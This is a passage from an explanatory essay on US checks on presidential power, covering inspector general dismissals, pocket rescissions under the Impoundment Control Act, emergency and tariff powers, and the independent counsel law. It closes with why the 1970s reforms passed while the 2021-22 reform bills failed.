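Mark Greenblatt, the dismissed inspector general of the Interior Department, treated the ruling as a vindication, saying in *District Court Ruling on Dismissal of IGs* (2025) that it confirmed the dismissals had violated the law. The ruling did confirm this, but it also showed future presidents that they might face very few consequences for such a violation. This is partly because the 30-day notice period exists so that members of Congress can object before an inspector leaves, while the inspectors could show only their own loss of a month in office and some pay.

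The docket through July 2026 shows no appeal by either side, so no appeals court has reviewed the decision. Reyes had paused the case to wait for a Supreme Court ruling. On 20 July, after that ruling, she told both sides to prepare for motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide a case without a trial. The remaining dispute is mainly about ordinary legal remedies such as back pay.

### Vacant posts, acting inspectors and withheld money

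A president can also weaken an inspector's office by leaving the top job empty. The State Department had no confirmed inspector general from early 2008 until September 2013, a gap that covered all of Obama's first term. Acting inspectors can do good work, but they know that a president can replace them more easily than confirmed ones, and some want the permanent job.

Most of the inspector general posts that Trump emptied in January 2025 were still vacant more than eight months later, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a left-leaning research institute. The center counts his dismissal of another Senate-confirmed inspector general that October as the 17th such removal of the year, which implies that he removed slightly fewer than 17 in January. In early November the administration reportedly removed the acting inspector general of the Federal Housing Finance Agency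 for trying to give information to Congress and federal prosecutors. Bill Pulte, later the acting director of national intelligence, then ran the agency.

Inspectors general are also vulnerable through their funding. The law lets them tell Congress when a president's budget request would seriously hamper their offices, but that provision does not help if the administration withholds money Congress has already provided. In October 2025 the administration cut off funding for the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), and the council's website, which housed inspectors' reports from across the government, went offline. CIGIE's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* lists 34 permanent staff for the council, which trains investigators and handles problems that cross agency lines. The cutoff made inspectors' work harder for the public and Congress to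 find, though it did not close any inspector's office.

The removal rule does not require a president to explain himself to Congress when he uses any of these methods. The 2022 law limited who could serve as an acting inspector general but could not make a president nominate a permanent one.

### The case for dismissal at will

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court made it much harder for Congress to give inspectors general firmer protection against dismissal. *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. A 1914 law allowed presidents to dismiss commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Trump had dismissed her without claiming any of these. The Court struck down the limit by 6 to 3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld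 it.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person so that voters know whom to blame. Officials who use that power must answer to the president, and he cannot control officials he cannot dismiss. The court also doubted that independence from the president makes officials neutral, because it may just make them more obedient to Congress. This objection applies more strongly to inspectors general than to most officials, because the law requires them to report to Congress. A president who could not dismiss an incompetent or partisan inspector would also have to take responsibility for that person's work. Cuffari's case shows that bad inspectors exist, and CIGIE's integrity committee, the subject of GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026), can investigate them but cannot dismiss them.

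In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that the Constitution does not mention removal in this context and that Congress had been creating independent agencies for more than a century. Defenders of inspectors general can argue more narrowly that Roberts was concerned with officials who make rules, decide cases and sue companies in the government's name. An inspector general does none of this and cannot overrule decisions by the president or his appointees, so protecting one from dismissal takes very little control away from the president. If he can dismiss inspectors general at will, he can remove one who is investigating his administration.

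This is a good argument for treating inspectors differently, but it may not persuade the present court. Inspectors do subpoena private companies, and the majority in *Slaughter* declined to define the limits of executive power. Before that ruling, the court had recognised an exception for "inferior officers", who are supervised by another official, if they had limited duties and made no policy. Inspectors general arguably fit that description. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the ruling left the status of inferior officers open.

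The administration argues that Congress cannot protect them either. In March 2026 the board that hears federal employees' appeals agreed, in a case brought by two dismissed immigration judges. The full Federal Circuit, a specialised appeals court, then took up the case. Nicholas Bednar, a law professor, told CBS News that he expects it to reach the Supreme Court (*Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power*).

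*Slaughter* did not strike down any part of the Inspector General Act, which has never restricted a president's grounds for dismissal. But the decision probably rules out the House's 2021 proposal, at least for inspectors the president appoints. The duty to give notice and reasons is easier to defend, because it delays a dismissal by a month but doesn't prevent it.

In November 2026 a federal appeals court let a different kind of procedure stand. Congress had barred anyone in 2021 from dismissing the director of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, without an advisory board's approval. Officials removed the director, Michael Abramowitz, in 2025 without that approval. The court unanimously upheld an order protecting his job, according to RedState's *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit in Voice of America* (2026). The judges held that the law was consistent with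 *Slaughter* because the president can dismiss the board's members, who can in turn remove the director.

Abramowitz kept his job while the inspectors general lost theirs largely because his statute required someone else's consent, so the government could not cure the violation just by waiting 30 days. Congress could not easily copy this rule for inspectors appointed by the president, because the Supreme Court held in 1926 that he does not need the Senate's consent to dismiss such officers. The rule is more plausible for inspectors appointed by an agency's board. The Postal Service already has a similar one. Seven of the nine postal governors must agree to dismiss its inspector general, and they must have cause (Congressional Research Service, 2020).

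In the Voice of America case, Trump had dismissed six of the advisory board's seven members in January 2025 and had not replaced them. He may have to nominate new members and get the Senate to confirm them before he can lawfully remove Abramowitz.

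## Budget, emergency-power and special-prosecutor laws of the same years

Inspectors general can expose unlawful conduct but cannot sue to stop it. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 gave Congress's auditor the power to sue a president who refuses to spend money Congress has appropriated. The Ethics in Government Act of 1978 let judges choose the prosecutor who would investigate a president or his senior officials. The emergency laws of 1976 and 1977 relied on Congress to end an emergency by its own vote. After *Chadha* made that much harder, the most effective limit on emergency powers came from lawsuits by importers.

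### What Nixon withheld

Earlier presidents had also impounded money, or refused to spend it, but Nixon did so on a large scale to cut programmes he disliked. In October 1972 Congress overrode his veto of a clean water law that provided up to $11 billion over two years for sewage treatment works. Nixon then told the Environmental Protection Agency to release no more than $5 billion of it.

States, organisations and individuals filed more than 60 lawsuits over Nixon's impoundments, according to Justice Elena Kagan's dissent in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025). Courts consistently rejected his claim that the Constitution let him withhold money, so the cases usually depended on whether a particular law required the spending or only permitted it. The administration often lost on that question too, and Nixon's budget director acknowledged that the lawsuits had helped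 persuade him to abandon the tactic. Nixon signed the Impoundment Control Act in July 1974. Seven months later, in *Train v. City of New York*, the Supreme Court ruled that the administration had to release the sewage money.

### How a president asks to cancel spending

Under the act, a president who wants to cancel spending sends Congress a "special message" proposing a rescission. He may withhold the money for 45 days of continuous session while Congress considers a bill to approve the cut, and senators cannot filibuster that bill. If Congress has not passed it by then, he must release the money. Like the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution, this deadline is supposed to bind the president even if Congress does nothing.

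The Government Accountability Office (GAO), as Congress's auditor is now called, reviews each message. Its head, the comptroller general, reports unlawful withholding to Congress and, after 25 more days of session, can sue to have the money released. The GAO has sued only once, over housing subsidies in 1975, and dropped the case when the Ford administration released the money.

The act's one-chamber veto over spending delays was unconstitutional under *Chadha*. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that Congress would not have granted the power to delay spending without the veto, so the president lost that power too. In *Chadha* itself, the executive branch had kept the power that the veto was meant to check. Congress then allowed delays only for a few purposes, such as saving money through greater efficiency, and not for policy reasons.

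### How a late request runs out the clock

The fiscal year ends on 30 September, and after that day an agency generally cannot make new commitments with money that expires then. In a pocket rescission, a president sends his request so late in the fiscal year that he can withhold the money until it expires, without any vote in Congress. The table compares an ordinary request with the two late ones that Trump sent in his second term. It counts every calendar day, but the law excludes days when either chamber is away for more than three days, so the 45 days may end later than the table shows.

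| | June 2025 | August 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of request | 3 June | 28 August | 25 September |
| Days left in the fiscal year | 119 | 33 | 5 |
| Earliest end of the 45 days | 18 July | 12 October | 9 November |
| Amount | About $9 billion | $4.9 billion | $810 million |
| Vote in Congress | Approved in July | None | None before the money expired |

The foreign aid request of 28 August would have had to arrive by 16 August to give Congress its full 45 days. The comptroller general's power to sue is of little help against such a late request. Even if the office had reported to Congress at once, it could not have sued until 22 September, eight days before the money expired. In 2026 the same wait would have lasted until at least 20 October.

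CBS News' *Trump cancels nearly $1 billion in spending approved by Congress* describes the August request as the first pocket rescission since 1977, under Carter. The June request had led to the first rescission law under the act's procedure since 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025). Trump therefore had a lawful way to cut spending that had worked a few weeks earlier, but it required a vote he might lose.

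GAO considers pocket rescissions illegal, reasoning that the act permits only a temporary hold and requires the president to release the money unless Congress cancels it. The administration argues that the act lets a president withhold money for 45 days and makes no exception for the end of the fiscal year. The Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) accepts that the act does not directly address late requests, and blames Congress for discussing the problem for decades without amending the law. The act's silence on late requests helps the administration a little, but the administration's reading would let a president use a procedure for requesting cuts to make them without Congress's approval, which is what Congress passed the act to prevent.

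### The Supreme Court's preliminary view

Organisations that depended on the foreign aid had been in court since early 2025 over the freeze Trump imposed on his first day back in office. On 13 August the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, overturned an order to release the money. The judges held that the organisations had no right to sue and that the comptroller general could do so instead. On 28 August the judges withdrew the part of their opinion that said the Impoundment Control Act barred suits under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions, and let their ruling against the order take effect. According to SCOTUSblog, the government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the president "then swiftly transmitted" his request to cancel the funds.

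On 3 September a district judge issued a new order requiring the administration to commit $10.5 billion before the money expired. On 26 September the Supreme Court suspended that order for the $4 billion covered by Trump's rescission request, and those funds lapsed four days later. The majority thought the government had sufficiently shown, "at this early stage", that the Impoundment Control Act rules out private suits of this kind. It called this view preliminary and did not decide whether pocket rescissions are lawful.

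Kagan, with two other justices, objected that the act begins by saying that nothing in it affects "the claims or defenses of any party to litigation concerning any impoundment." The government replied that this protected only lawsuits already under way in 1974, but the text contains no such limit. In August the government had told the appeals court that private parties could still sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. Kagan's reading also fits the history better. Private lawsuits had just helped Congress defeat Nixon, so Congress had little reason to abolish them.

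Trump used the same method again on 25 September 2026 to cancel $810 million across 11 accounts. The House had already announced it would be away until November. Some conservative Republicans praised the savings, but Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the move unlawful and said the budget office appeared to have held the money back for months to make the cancellation possible. Democrats tried to pass a bill to reverse it and ban cancellation requests within 90 days of the money's expiry, but a Republican senator blocked the bill, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026).

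Seven states and several groups of grant recipients sued within days, as Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026) reports. Late on 30 September, Judge Jia Cobb suspended that night's deadline for about $56 million in housing counselling grants until she could hear both sides. Miller's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump’s efforts to cut $56M in housing funding* reports that the government argued that courts cannot override deadlines that Congress set. The housing groups also claim that the administration punished them for their views, in breach of the First Amendment. This claim may fall outside the Supreme Court's 2025 order, which dealt with one based on spending laws.

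### Who will head the auditor

If the Supreme Court's preliminary view holds, enforcing the act will depend mostly on the comptroller general, who heads GAO. GAO has repeatedly found violations by Trump's budget office, in a dozen reports according to FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*, but it had not sued by mid-November 2026. It has had an acting head since December 2025. Budget director Russell Vought calls GAO "hyper partisan" and accuses it of changing its position depending on who is president. In 2025 House Republicans advanced a bill to cut GAO's funding by about $500 million and bar it from suing over impoundments.

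A court might also rule that the comptroller general cannot constitutionally bring such a suit. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give him executive powers, because Congress can remove him. A president could argue that suing to enforce the law is an executive power.

Trump has nominated Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy, to lead the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for the next 15-year term. By law a commission of ten recommends at least three candidates, but the White House did not wait for its list. Ueland told senators that he would not be "a stooge" or "a lackey". Senator James Lankford, a Republican who supports him, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law but was less sure about its spirit. On 1 December a Senate committee advanced the nomination by 8 votes to 7, according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO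 in party-line vote*. If the full Senate confirms him before Democrats take control in January, the official with the clearest right to sue over impoundments will be a former deputy to Vought, whose office is accused of making them.

### Emergencies that Congress cannot easily end

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires a president to declare an emergency formally and name the laws whose special powers he will use. A president can renew an emergency each year without a vote in Congress, and every president since Carter has renewed the one Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Congress therefore relied on its power to end an emergency by concurrent resolution. *Chadha* made that power practically useless, and in 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which a president can veto.

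In early 2019 Congress gave President Trump $1.375 billion for barriers on the Mexican border, far less than the $5.7 billion he wanted. On 15 February he declared an emergency so that he could also use military construction money. "I didn't need to do this," he said that day, explaining that he wanted to build faster. The House voted to end the emergency by 245 to 182, and the Senate by 59 to 41, with 12 Republicans in favour. Under the National Emergencies Act as passed in 1976, those votes would have ended the emergency. Instead, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell 38 votes short.

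The 1985 version still guarantees a quick floor vote in both chambers, unless a majority suspends the procedure. The House did this in March 2025 for resolutions against an emergency Trump had declared to justify tariffs. It adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for those resolutions, so the law's deadlines for a vote could not run out.

### The tariff ruling and the people who could sue

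The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat freeze assets, block transactions and regulate imports. Presidents before Trump used it mainly for sanctions and never for tariffs. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used them to impose tariffs. These began at 25 per cent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 per cent on most Chinese goods, with a further duty of at least 10 per cent on imports from nearly every trading partner.

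On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that the 1977 act does not authorise tariffs. According to Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a power to "regulate" imports does not necessarily include the power to tax them, which the Constitution gives to Congress. The government had a serious counterargument, because Nixon had put a 10 per cent surcharge on imports in 1971, an appeals court had upheld it under an earlier law that also used the word "regulate", and Congress then repeated the word in the 1977 act.

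The importers had standing because each had paid a tax, or soon would, and a court could stop the tax or order a refund. Members of Congress usually lack standing when a president takes over Congress's power, because they have lost nothing personally. In 1996, for example, Congress let presidents cancel individual items in spending laws after signing them. Six members sued, but in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) the Supreme Court dismissed their case because all members shared the loss of power equally. The next year, New York City and others who stood to lose money from President Clinton's cancellations won the same challenge.

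But people who are harmed cannot always get a court to rule on their case. The foreign aid organisations stood to lose far more than many importers did, yet the Supreme Court thought they probably had no right to sue. Importers could go to a specialised trade court that Congress had set up to hear tariff disputes. Even so, the ruling described in the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) concerned what the act permits. The Court did not decide whether drug trafficking and trade deficits were real emergencies, and a president can still declare an emergency to use any power that Congress has clearly granted.

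### The independent counsel

Nixon was able to have Archibald Cox fired because Cox worked for the Justice Department. In the Ethics in Government Act of 1978, Congress tried to prevent a repeat by taking the choice of prosecutor away from the administration. If the attorney general received credible evidence against the president or another senior official, he had up to 90 days to look into it. He then had to ask a panel of three judges to appoint a special prosecutor, unless he found no reasonable grounds to go further. The judges chose the prosecutor, whose title became "independent counsel" in 1983, and defined the subject of the inquiry. The attorney general could dismiss the counsel only for good cause or incapacity.

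In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) the Supreme Court upheld the independent counsel law by 7 to 1. Independent counsel Alexia Morrison was investigating Theodore Olson, a former head of the Office of Legal Counsel, over his testimony to Congress. Olson, who was never charged, argued that Morrison had no lawful authority. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the majority that she was an inferior officer with a limited task, so judges could appoint her, and that the attorney general's power to dismiss her for cause left the president enough control. In dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that prosecution is an executive power, so the president must control all of it. He also warned that a prosecutor with one target and no other cases to pursue would keep looking until he found something to charge.

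Republicans came to share Scalia's worry during Iran-Contra. Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel, investigated for more than six years and won convictions against 11 people, though appeals courts overturned two. Four days before the 1992 election, he brought a new charge against Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, and released a note suggesting that President Bush had known more about the arms sales than he had admitted. Bush lost the election and pardoned Weinberger and five others that December. Republicans opposed renewing the law, and it lapsed the same month.

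A Democratic Congress revived the independent counsel law in 1994 with Clinton's support. The judges then appointed Kenneth Starr to investigate Whitewater, a failed land investment by the Clintons in Arkansas. By 1998 Starr was investigating whether Clinton had lied under oath about an affair with Monica Lewinsky, a White House intern. The House impeached Clinton that December, and the Senate acquitted him. Many Democrats now shared the Republicans' complaint of 1992, and Clinton's attorney general, Janet Reno, and Starr himself advised Congress against renewing the law. It expired on 30 June 1999.

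Under the regulations that replaced the independent counsel law, the attorney general appoints and can remove a special counsel, and a later attorney general can repeal the regulations. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed the classified documents case against Trump because she found that no statute authorised the special counsel's appointment. If Congress passed a new independent counsel law, its defenders would need the Supreme Court to uphold *Morrison*, but the Court has since expanded the president's power to remove officials.

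The independent counsel law no longer binds anyone. The Impoundment Control Act still governs a president's request to cancel spending if he sends it early in the fiscal year, but at the end of the year the act binds him only if the comptroller general sues in time or the courts let grant recipients sue. The 1977 emergency powers act limits presidents most in practice, because importers and others can sue if they can show that an order cost them money. Their lawsuits can stop a president from using powers the act does not grant, but Congress still needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to end the emergency itself against his will.

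## Why the laws passed in the 1970s and similar bills failed in 2021–2022

Congress let the independent counsel law expire after investigations under it had hurt administrations of both parties. In the 1970s, members had been more willing to limit presidents of their own party. Congress overrode vetoes by the Republican presidents Nixon and Ford, then passed FISA, the Inspector General Act and the Ethics in Government Act when Democrats held both Congress and the presidency. Democrats again controlled both after Trump's first term and attempted similar reforms, but very little became law.

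### Distrust and an unpopular president

In 1964, 77 per cent of Americans said they trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. That share fell to 53 per cent in October 1972 and 36 per cent in December 1974 (Bell 2025, *Public Trust in Government*). Between the 1972 and 1974 surveys, trust fell fastest among Republicans, from 62 to 38 per cent, although their party held the presidency throughout. Democrats were at 36 per cent by December 1974, so supporters of both parties distrusted Washington about equally.

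Low trust in government cannot have been enough to produce reform. Trust was even lower in October 1980, at 25 per cent, when the reform period was ending, and it was 24 per cent in April 2021. But in 2021 trust differed sharply by party, at 36 per cent among Democrats and 9 per cent among Republicans. Republicans who distrusted President Biden's administration might in principle have welcomed limits on it, but Democrats proposed the limits and presented them as a response to Trump.

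Nixon's Gallup approval rating fell from 68 per cent in January 1973 to 48 per cent in April and 31 per cent in August, according to *How the Watergate crisis eroded public support for Richard Nixon* (Kohut, 2014). By then 71 per cent of Americans said they had watched the Senate's Watergate hearings live. Inflation and long queues for petrol in early 1974 also hurt Nixon, according to Gallup, which put his approval at 24 per cent just before he resigned.

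Many people who disapproved of Nixon still did not want him removed. In November 1973, the month Congress overrode his veto of the War Powers Resolution, 38 per cent thought he should leave office and 51 per cent did not. A clear majority of 57 per cent supported removal only in August 1974, after the House Judiciary Committee had voted to impeach him. Murray (2017) argues in *Public Opinion on Impeachment* that congressional leaders influenced the public as much as the news did. Congress was therefore able to pass a binding limit on Nixon's powers nine months before a clear majority wanted him removed.

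### The 1974 election and power inside Congress

In November 1974 the Democrats won 291 of the 435 House seats, one more than two-thirds. About 75 of them were new members, whom the press called "Watergate babies". This landslide doesn't explain all the reforms, because some of the most important became law before the new members took office. The War Powers Resolution and the Impoundment Control Act were law before the election, and the outgoing Congress overrode Ford's veto of the Freedom of Information Act amendments about two weeks after it.

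The new members had more influence on the intelligence inquiries of 1975. According to *An Era of Inquiry* (Wooten, 2009), many of them arrived in the House ready to challenge the president. Even so, the Democrats did not vote as a bloc. In January 1976, the House voted to suppress the Pike Committee's report. At least 102 of the 246 votes for suppression must have come from Democrats, because there were only 144 Republicans.

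The table shows how many seats the Democrats held after each election. The 2021 Senate figure includes two independents who sat with them.

| Congress | President | Democrats in the House | Democrats in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–74 | Nixon, then Ford | 242 | 56 |
| 1975–76 | Ford | 291 | 60, later 61 |
| 1977–78 | Carter | 292 | 61 |
| 2021–22 | Biden | 222 | 50 |

Since 1975 it has taken 60 senators to end a filibuster on most bills. The Democrats had enough seats to do this alone under Carter, while under Biden they needed ten Republicans. But party totals were a poorer guide to votes in the 1970s than in 2021, because both parties were more ideologically mixed. Conservative southern Democrats often voted with Republicans, and liberal Republicans such as Jacob Javits often voted with Democrats. The Pew Research Center counted more than 160 moderates in Congress in 1971–72 and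 about two dozen fifty years later.

Nixon's opponents depended on that mixture. Even if every House Democrat had voted to override his veto of the War Powers Resolution, they would have needed 38 Republicans. In *Restoring the Balance*, Warburg (2021) notes that leaders of both parties reasserted Congress's powers in the 1970s. He thinks today's remaining moderates see little electoral benefit and considerable risk in taking up foreign policy.

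Power also shifted from committee chairmen, some of whom had shielded the agencies from scrutiny, to junior members. In 1967 Richard Russell, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, told the CIA's director to get his personal approval before granting other members' requests for briefings. Russell died in 1971. In January 1975 House Democrats removed three long-serving chairmen, including Edward Hébert of the House Armed Services Committee, which showed the others that they could no longer ignore their colleagues.

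Congress hired more people to do the extra work. *Last Time Congress Got Its Mojo Back* (Wallach, 2019) reports that each House committee's permanent staff grew from 12 to 42, and that in 1975 senators won the right to an aide for each of their three committee assignments. These changes help explain the later oversight of intelligence better than they explain the War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed before most of them took effect.

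### Overriding Nixon, negotiating with Ford and Carter

Congress overrode Nixon's veto of the War Powers Resolution 18 days after the Saturday Night Massacre. It had failed to override any of his earlier vetoes that year, and the House had only four votes to spare. Nixon's weakness probably decided the result, since a slightly more popular president could have won enough votes to sustain the veto.

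Carter signed FISA and the Inspector General Act in October 1978, more than four years after Nixon resigned. Their supporters needed an administration willing to negotiate and several years to reach a compromise, but they did not need a two-thirds majority or a president in disgrace.

Ford had strong reasons to appear cooperative. He had become president without winning a national election, and his pardon of Nixon in September 1974 damaged him badly. In a poll that month, 53 per cent opposed a pardon if Nixon was found guilty, and 38 per cent supported one. In October Ford went before members of the House Judiciary Committee to answer suspicions that he had promised the pardon in exchange for the presidency. He also chose Edward Levi, a former law school dean with no part in the scandals, as attorney general. *The Rhythm of Reform* (Waldman, 2026) credits Ford and Levi with creating the expectation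 that the Justice Department should be largely independent of the White House.

But Ford also resisted reform. In October 1974, two months after taking office, he vetoed the Freedom of Information Act amendments, mainly because they let judges overrule the executive on whether a document should be secret. He also objected to the new deadlines and to wider access to investigators' files. The House overrode the veto by 371 to 31 and the Senate by 65 to 27.

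Ford's handling of the intelligence scandal may have made a congressional inquiry more likely. Wooten recounts that Ford said little for more than a week after Seymour Hersh's report on the CIA. He then set up a commission led by Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, with no members of Congress, and gave it three months to examine only the CIA's domestic activities. Many people suspected a whitewash. In the autumn of 1975, as the congressional inquiries continued, Ford dismissed the CIA's director, William Colby, who had seemed too willing to cooperate with the Senate.

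Ford was less supportive of Congress's reforms than *What Happened to Post-Trump Reform?* (Jurecic and Kent, 2022) suggests in describing both him and Carter as "broadly supportive." He mostly accepted rules that the executive branch would write and apply itself, such as Levi's guidelines for the FBI, but he fought measures that let judges or members of Congress examine secrets for themselves. He made an exception for the wiretapping bill of 1976, which officials facing lawsuits over wiretaps had their own reasons to want.

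Carter had less to defend because the abuses Congress wanted to prevent had happened under earlier presidents, so a new law would not look like a rebuke to him. He had campaigned in 1976 as an outsider who would never lie to voters, and his vice president, Walter Mondale, had served on the Church Committee. Carter still bargained over details, such as how inspectors general would report to Congress.

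### How the reform period ended

Support for reform was weakening by early 1976. Wooten describes an "investigative fatigue" that set in before the Church and Pike committees finished. A charter for the intelligence agencies then stalled, although the agencies gave the idea considerable support.

Events abroad strengthened the case for fewer restrictions. Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan the next month. In his January 1980 State of the Union address, Carter still asked for a charter, but he also wanted to remove "unwarranted restraints" on collecting intelligence. That autumn Congress passed the much shorter Intelligence Oversight Act.

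In November 1980 Ronald Reagan defeated Carter, and the Republicans won the Senate for the first time since 1952. Frank Church lost his seat, as did Birch Bayh, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Wooten dates the end of the reform period to 1981, when Reagan took office. Reagan put his campaign manager, William Casey, in charge of the CIA, and Casey worked with the White House to tighten the executive's control over intelligence.

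The charter was already in trouble, since Congress had failed to pass one in the quieter years before 1979, and that year's crises probably ended its chances. By then Congress had enacted FISA, which had a narrower subject and a clearer bargain with the executive.

### The Protecting Our Democracy Act

Trump's first term convinced many people in both parties that the 1970s laws had gaps. According to The Fulcrum, Jack Goldsmith said the term had shown the need for an overhaul "akin to the 1974 reforms". Adam Schiff, then a Democratic representative from California, introduced the Protecting Our Democracy Act in September 2020 and again a year later.

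The bill would have limited national emergencies, helped Congress enforce its subpoenas and required more disclosure about pardons. It would also have enforced the Constitution's ban on presidents taking payments from foreign governments, and let presidents dismiss inspectors general only for good cause. The House passed it in December 2021 by 220 to 208. Adam Kinzinger was the only Republican who voted for it, though the American Constitution Society (2022), a liberal legal group, called the vote bipartisan. The Senate never voted on the bill.

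Some of the bill's ideas had come from Republicans. Representative Darrell Issa had first suggested the subpoena provision. Senator Mike Lee proposed a measure, similar to one in the bill, to end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. Senate Democrats planned to break the package up to attract Republican votes. In late 2021 senators tried to attach Lee's proposal and new protections for inspectors general to the annual defence bill, but a procedural dispute prevented a vote on either.

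Jurecic and Kent think House Democrats made the reforms harder to pass by putting them all in one bill. Schiff first introduced it weeks before a presidential election and described it as the next step after Trump's impeachment. A Republican who agreed with Lee about emergencies would have had to support a bill that looked like a judgement on Trump, whom most Republican voters still admired.

Goldsmith and Bob Bauer, a White House counsel under Obama, had set out their own proposals in their book *After Trump*. In May 2023, *The Failure of Presidential Reform for a Second Trump Presidency* (Goldsmith 2023) gave several reasons for the lack of progress. Congress and the White House had other priorities, and the House had spent far more effort on investigating the attack of 6 January 2021 than on strengthening institutions. The executive branch had quietly opposed some limits on its own power,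 and many proposals seemed too hostile to Trump to win Republican votes. Goldsmith and Bauer still thought Congress could pass new rules on emergencies, war powers and temporary appointments, because these would favour neither party.

Biden promised during his campaign to strengthen the laws against abuse of the presidency. Yet according to *Where Is the Biden Administration on Presidential Reform?* (Goldsmith, 2021), by late November 2021 his White House had publicly backed only one specific measure, the repeal of the 2002 authorisation for war in Iraq. The administration acknowledged that no current operation depended on that authorisation alone.

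The Biden administration was more active in private, often opposing parts of the bill. House Democrats spent months revising it to meet the administration's concerns. The administration still objected to requiring good cause for dismissing inspectors general, and to giving Congress logs of White House contacts with the Justice Department. It also disliked a proposal to give Congress a clearer right to sue over subpoenas, at a time when Republicans seemed likely to win the House in 2022 and investigate Biden.

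Some of these objections had a serious legal basis. The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* suggests that the Court might well have struck down the rule on inspectors general. But constitutional doubts do not explain why the White House said so little about proposals that were easier to defend. *A Solution to Abuse of Executive Power* (Waldman, 2025) reports that Biden's officials were "not wild about" a bill that would restrict them even slightly.

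Parts of the programme did become law inside larger bills. A spending act in March 2022 included limits on withholding or diverting money, but the limits applied for only a year. The tighter rules on dismissing inspectors general followed that December, but without the requirement of good cause.

### The Electoral Count Reform Act

Congress did pass one major reform in response to the end of Trump's first term, the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022. Trump and his allies had used ambiguities in an 1887 law on how Congress counts the states' electoral votes to argue that Vice President Mike Pence could reject results on 6 January 2021. The 2022 act made clear that the vice president has no such power. It also raised the support required for an objection from one member of each chamber to one-fifth of each chamber's members.

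Susan Collins, a Republican senator from Maine, and Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, introduced the bill in July 2022. Its 39 sponsors included 22 Democrats and 16 Republicans, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Congress Updates the Electoral Count Act*. Both parties' Senate leaders were among them.

Senator Susan Collins' *Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022* records that a Senate committee approved the reform by 14 votes to 1. In December the Senate passed it by 68 to 29 as part of an annual spending bill. The committee's vote is better evidence of support for the reform, because senators had many other reasons to vote for or against the spending bill.

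Republicans also had an interest in the Electoral Count Reform Act, because Kamala Harris, a Democrat, would preside as vice president when Congress counted the next election's votes in January 2025. The act protected each party from future abuse by the other, and it took no power away from the president. Its passage shows that a closely divided Congress could still agree on a narrow rule when neither party knew whom it would help. The Protecting Our Democracy Act, by contrast, would have restricted Biden immediately.

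### Scandal, preparation and party interest

According to Waldman, long periods without change in American history have repeatedly ended in scandal and disruption, followed by a burst of reform. His examples include the years after the Civil War, the Progressive Era of the early twentieth century and the 1970s. He says reform follows scandal "often, but not always", and finds no comparable period of reform since the 1970s. This pattern fits the 1970s well but does not explain why some scandals did not lead to reform. After the press exposed the warrantless wiretapping programme in 2005, for example, Congress eventually gave the executive wider powers.

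Wallach's account supports the idea that Watergate changed members' minds. In 1970 Democrats in Congress were still trying to do more through the presidency and gave Nixon power over wages and prices that he said he did not want. By 1974 Congress had created its own budget office and restricted his ability to withhold money.

Wooten puts more weight on what came before the scandals. Some members of Congress had been asking for closer oversight of intelligence since the 1950s, but committee chairmen and presidents had blocked them. She finds that exposing an abuse was necessary for major change but often not enough. In September 1974, the New York Times revealed that the Nixon administration had spent more than $8 million on covert action against Chile's elected president, Salvador Allende, and had misled Congress about it. The revelation brought demands for tighter rules, but a major inquiry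 came only after Hersh's report in December about spying on Americans.

The ideas behind the laws on war powers, inspectors general and surveillance had also been around for years. Scandal gave their supporters the votes they had lacked. But reformers in 2021 also had detailed proposals and a recent scandal to point to, so a lack of preparation cannot explain why they failed.

Party interest explains more of the difference. An article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) observes that both parties object to the growth of presidential power when they are out of office and rely on it when they are in office. Jurecic and Kent write that in 2021 Democrats in Congress were reluctant to create powers that a Republican majority might soon use against Biden.

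In the 1970s the Democrats had much less reason to worry about this. They controlled the House from 1955 to 1995, so any power they gave to Congress was likely to stay in their hands, whoever was president. This may be why they were willing to restrict Carter as well as Nixon and Ford. Shared public distrust, Nixon's unpopularity and the wider range of views within each party better explain why some Republicans voted to override presidents of their own party.

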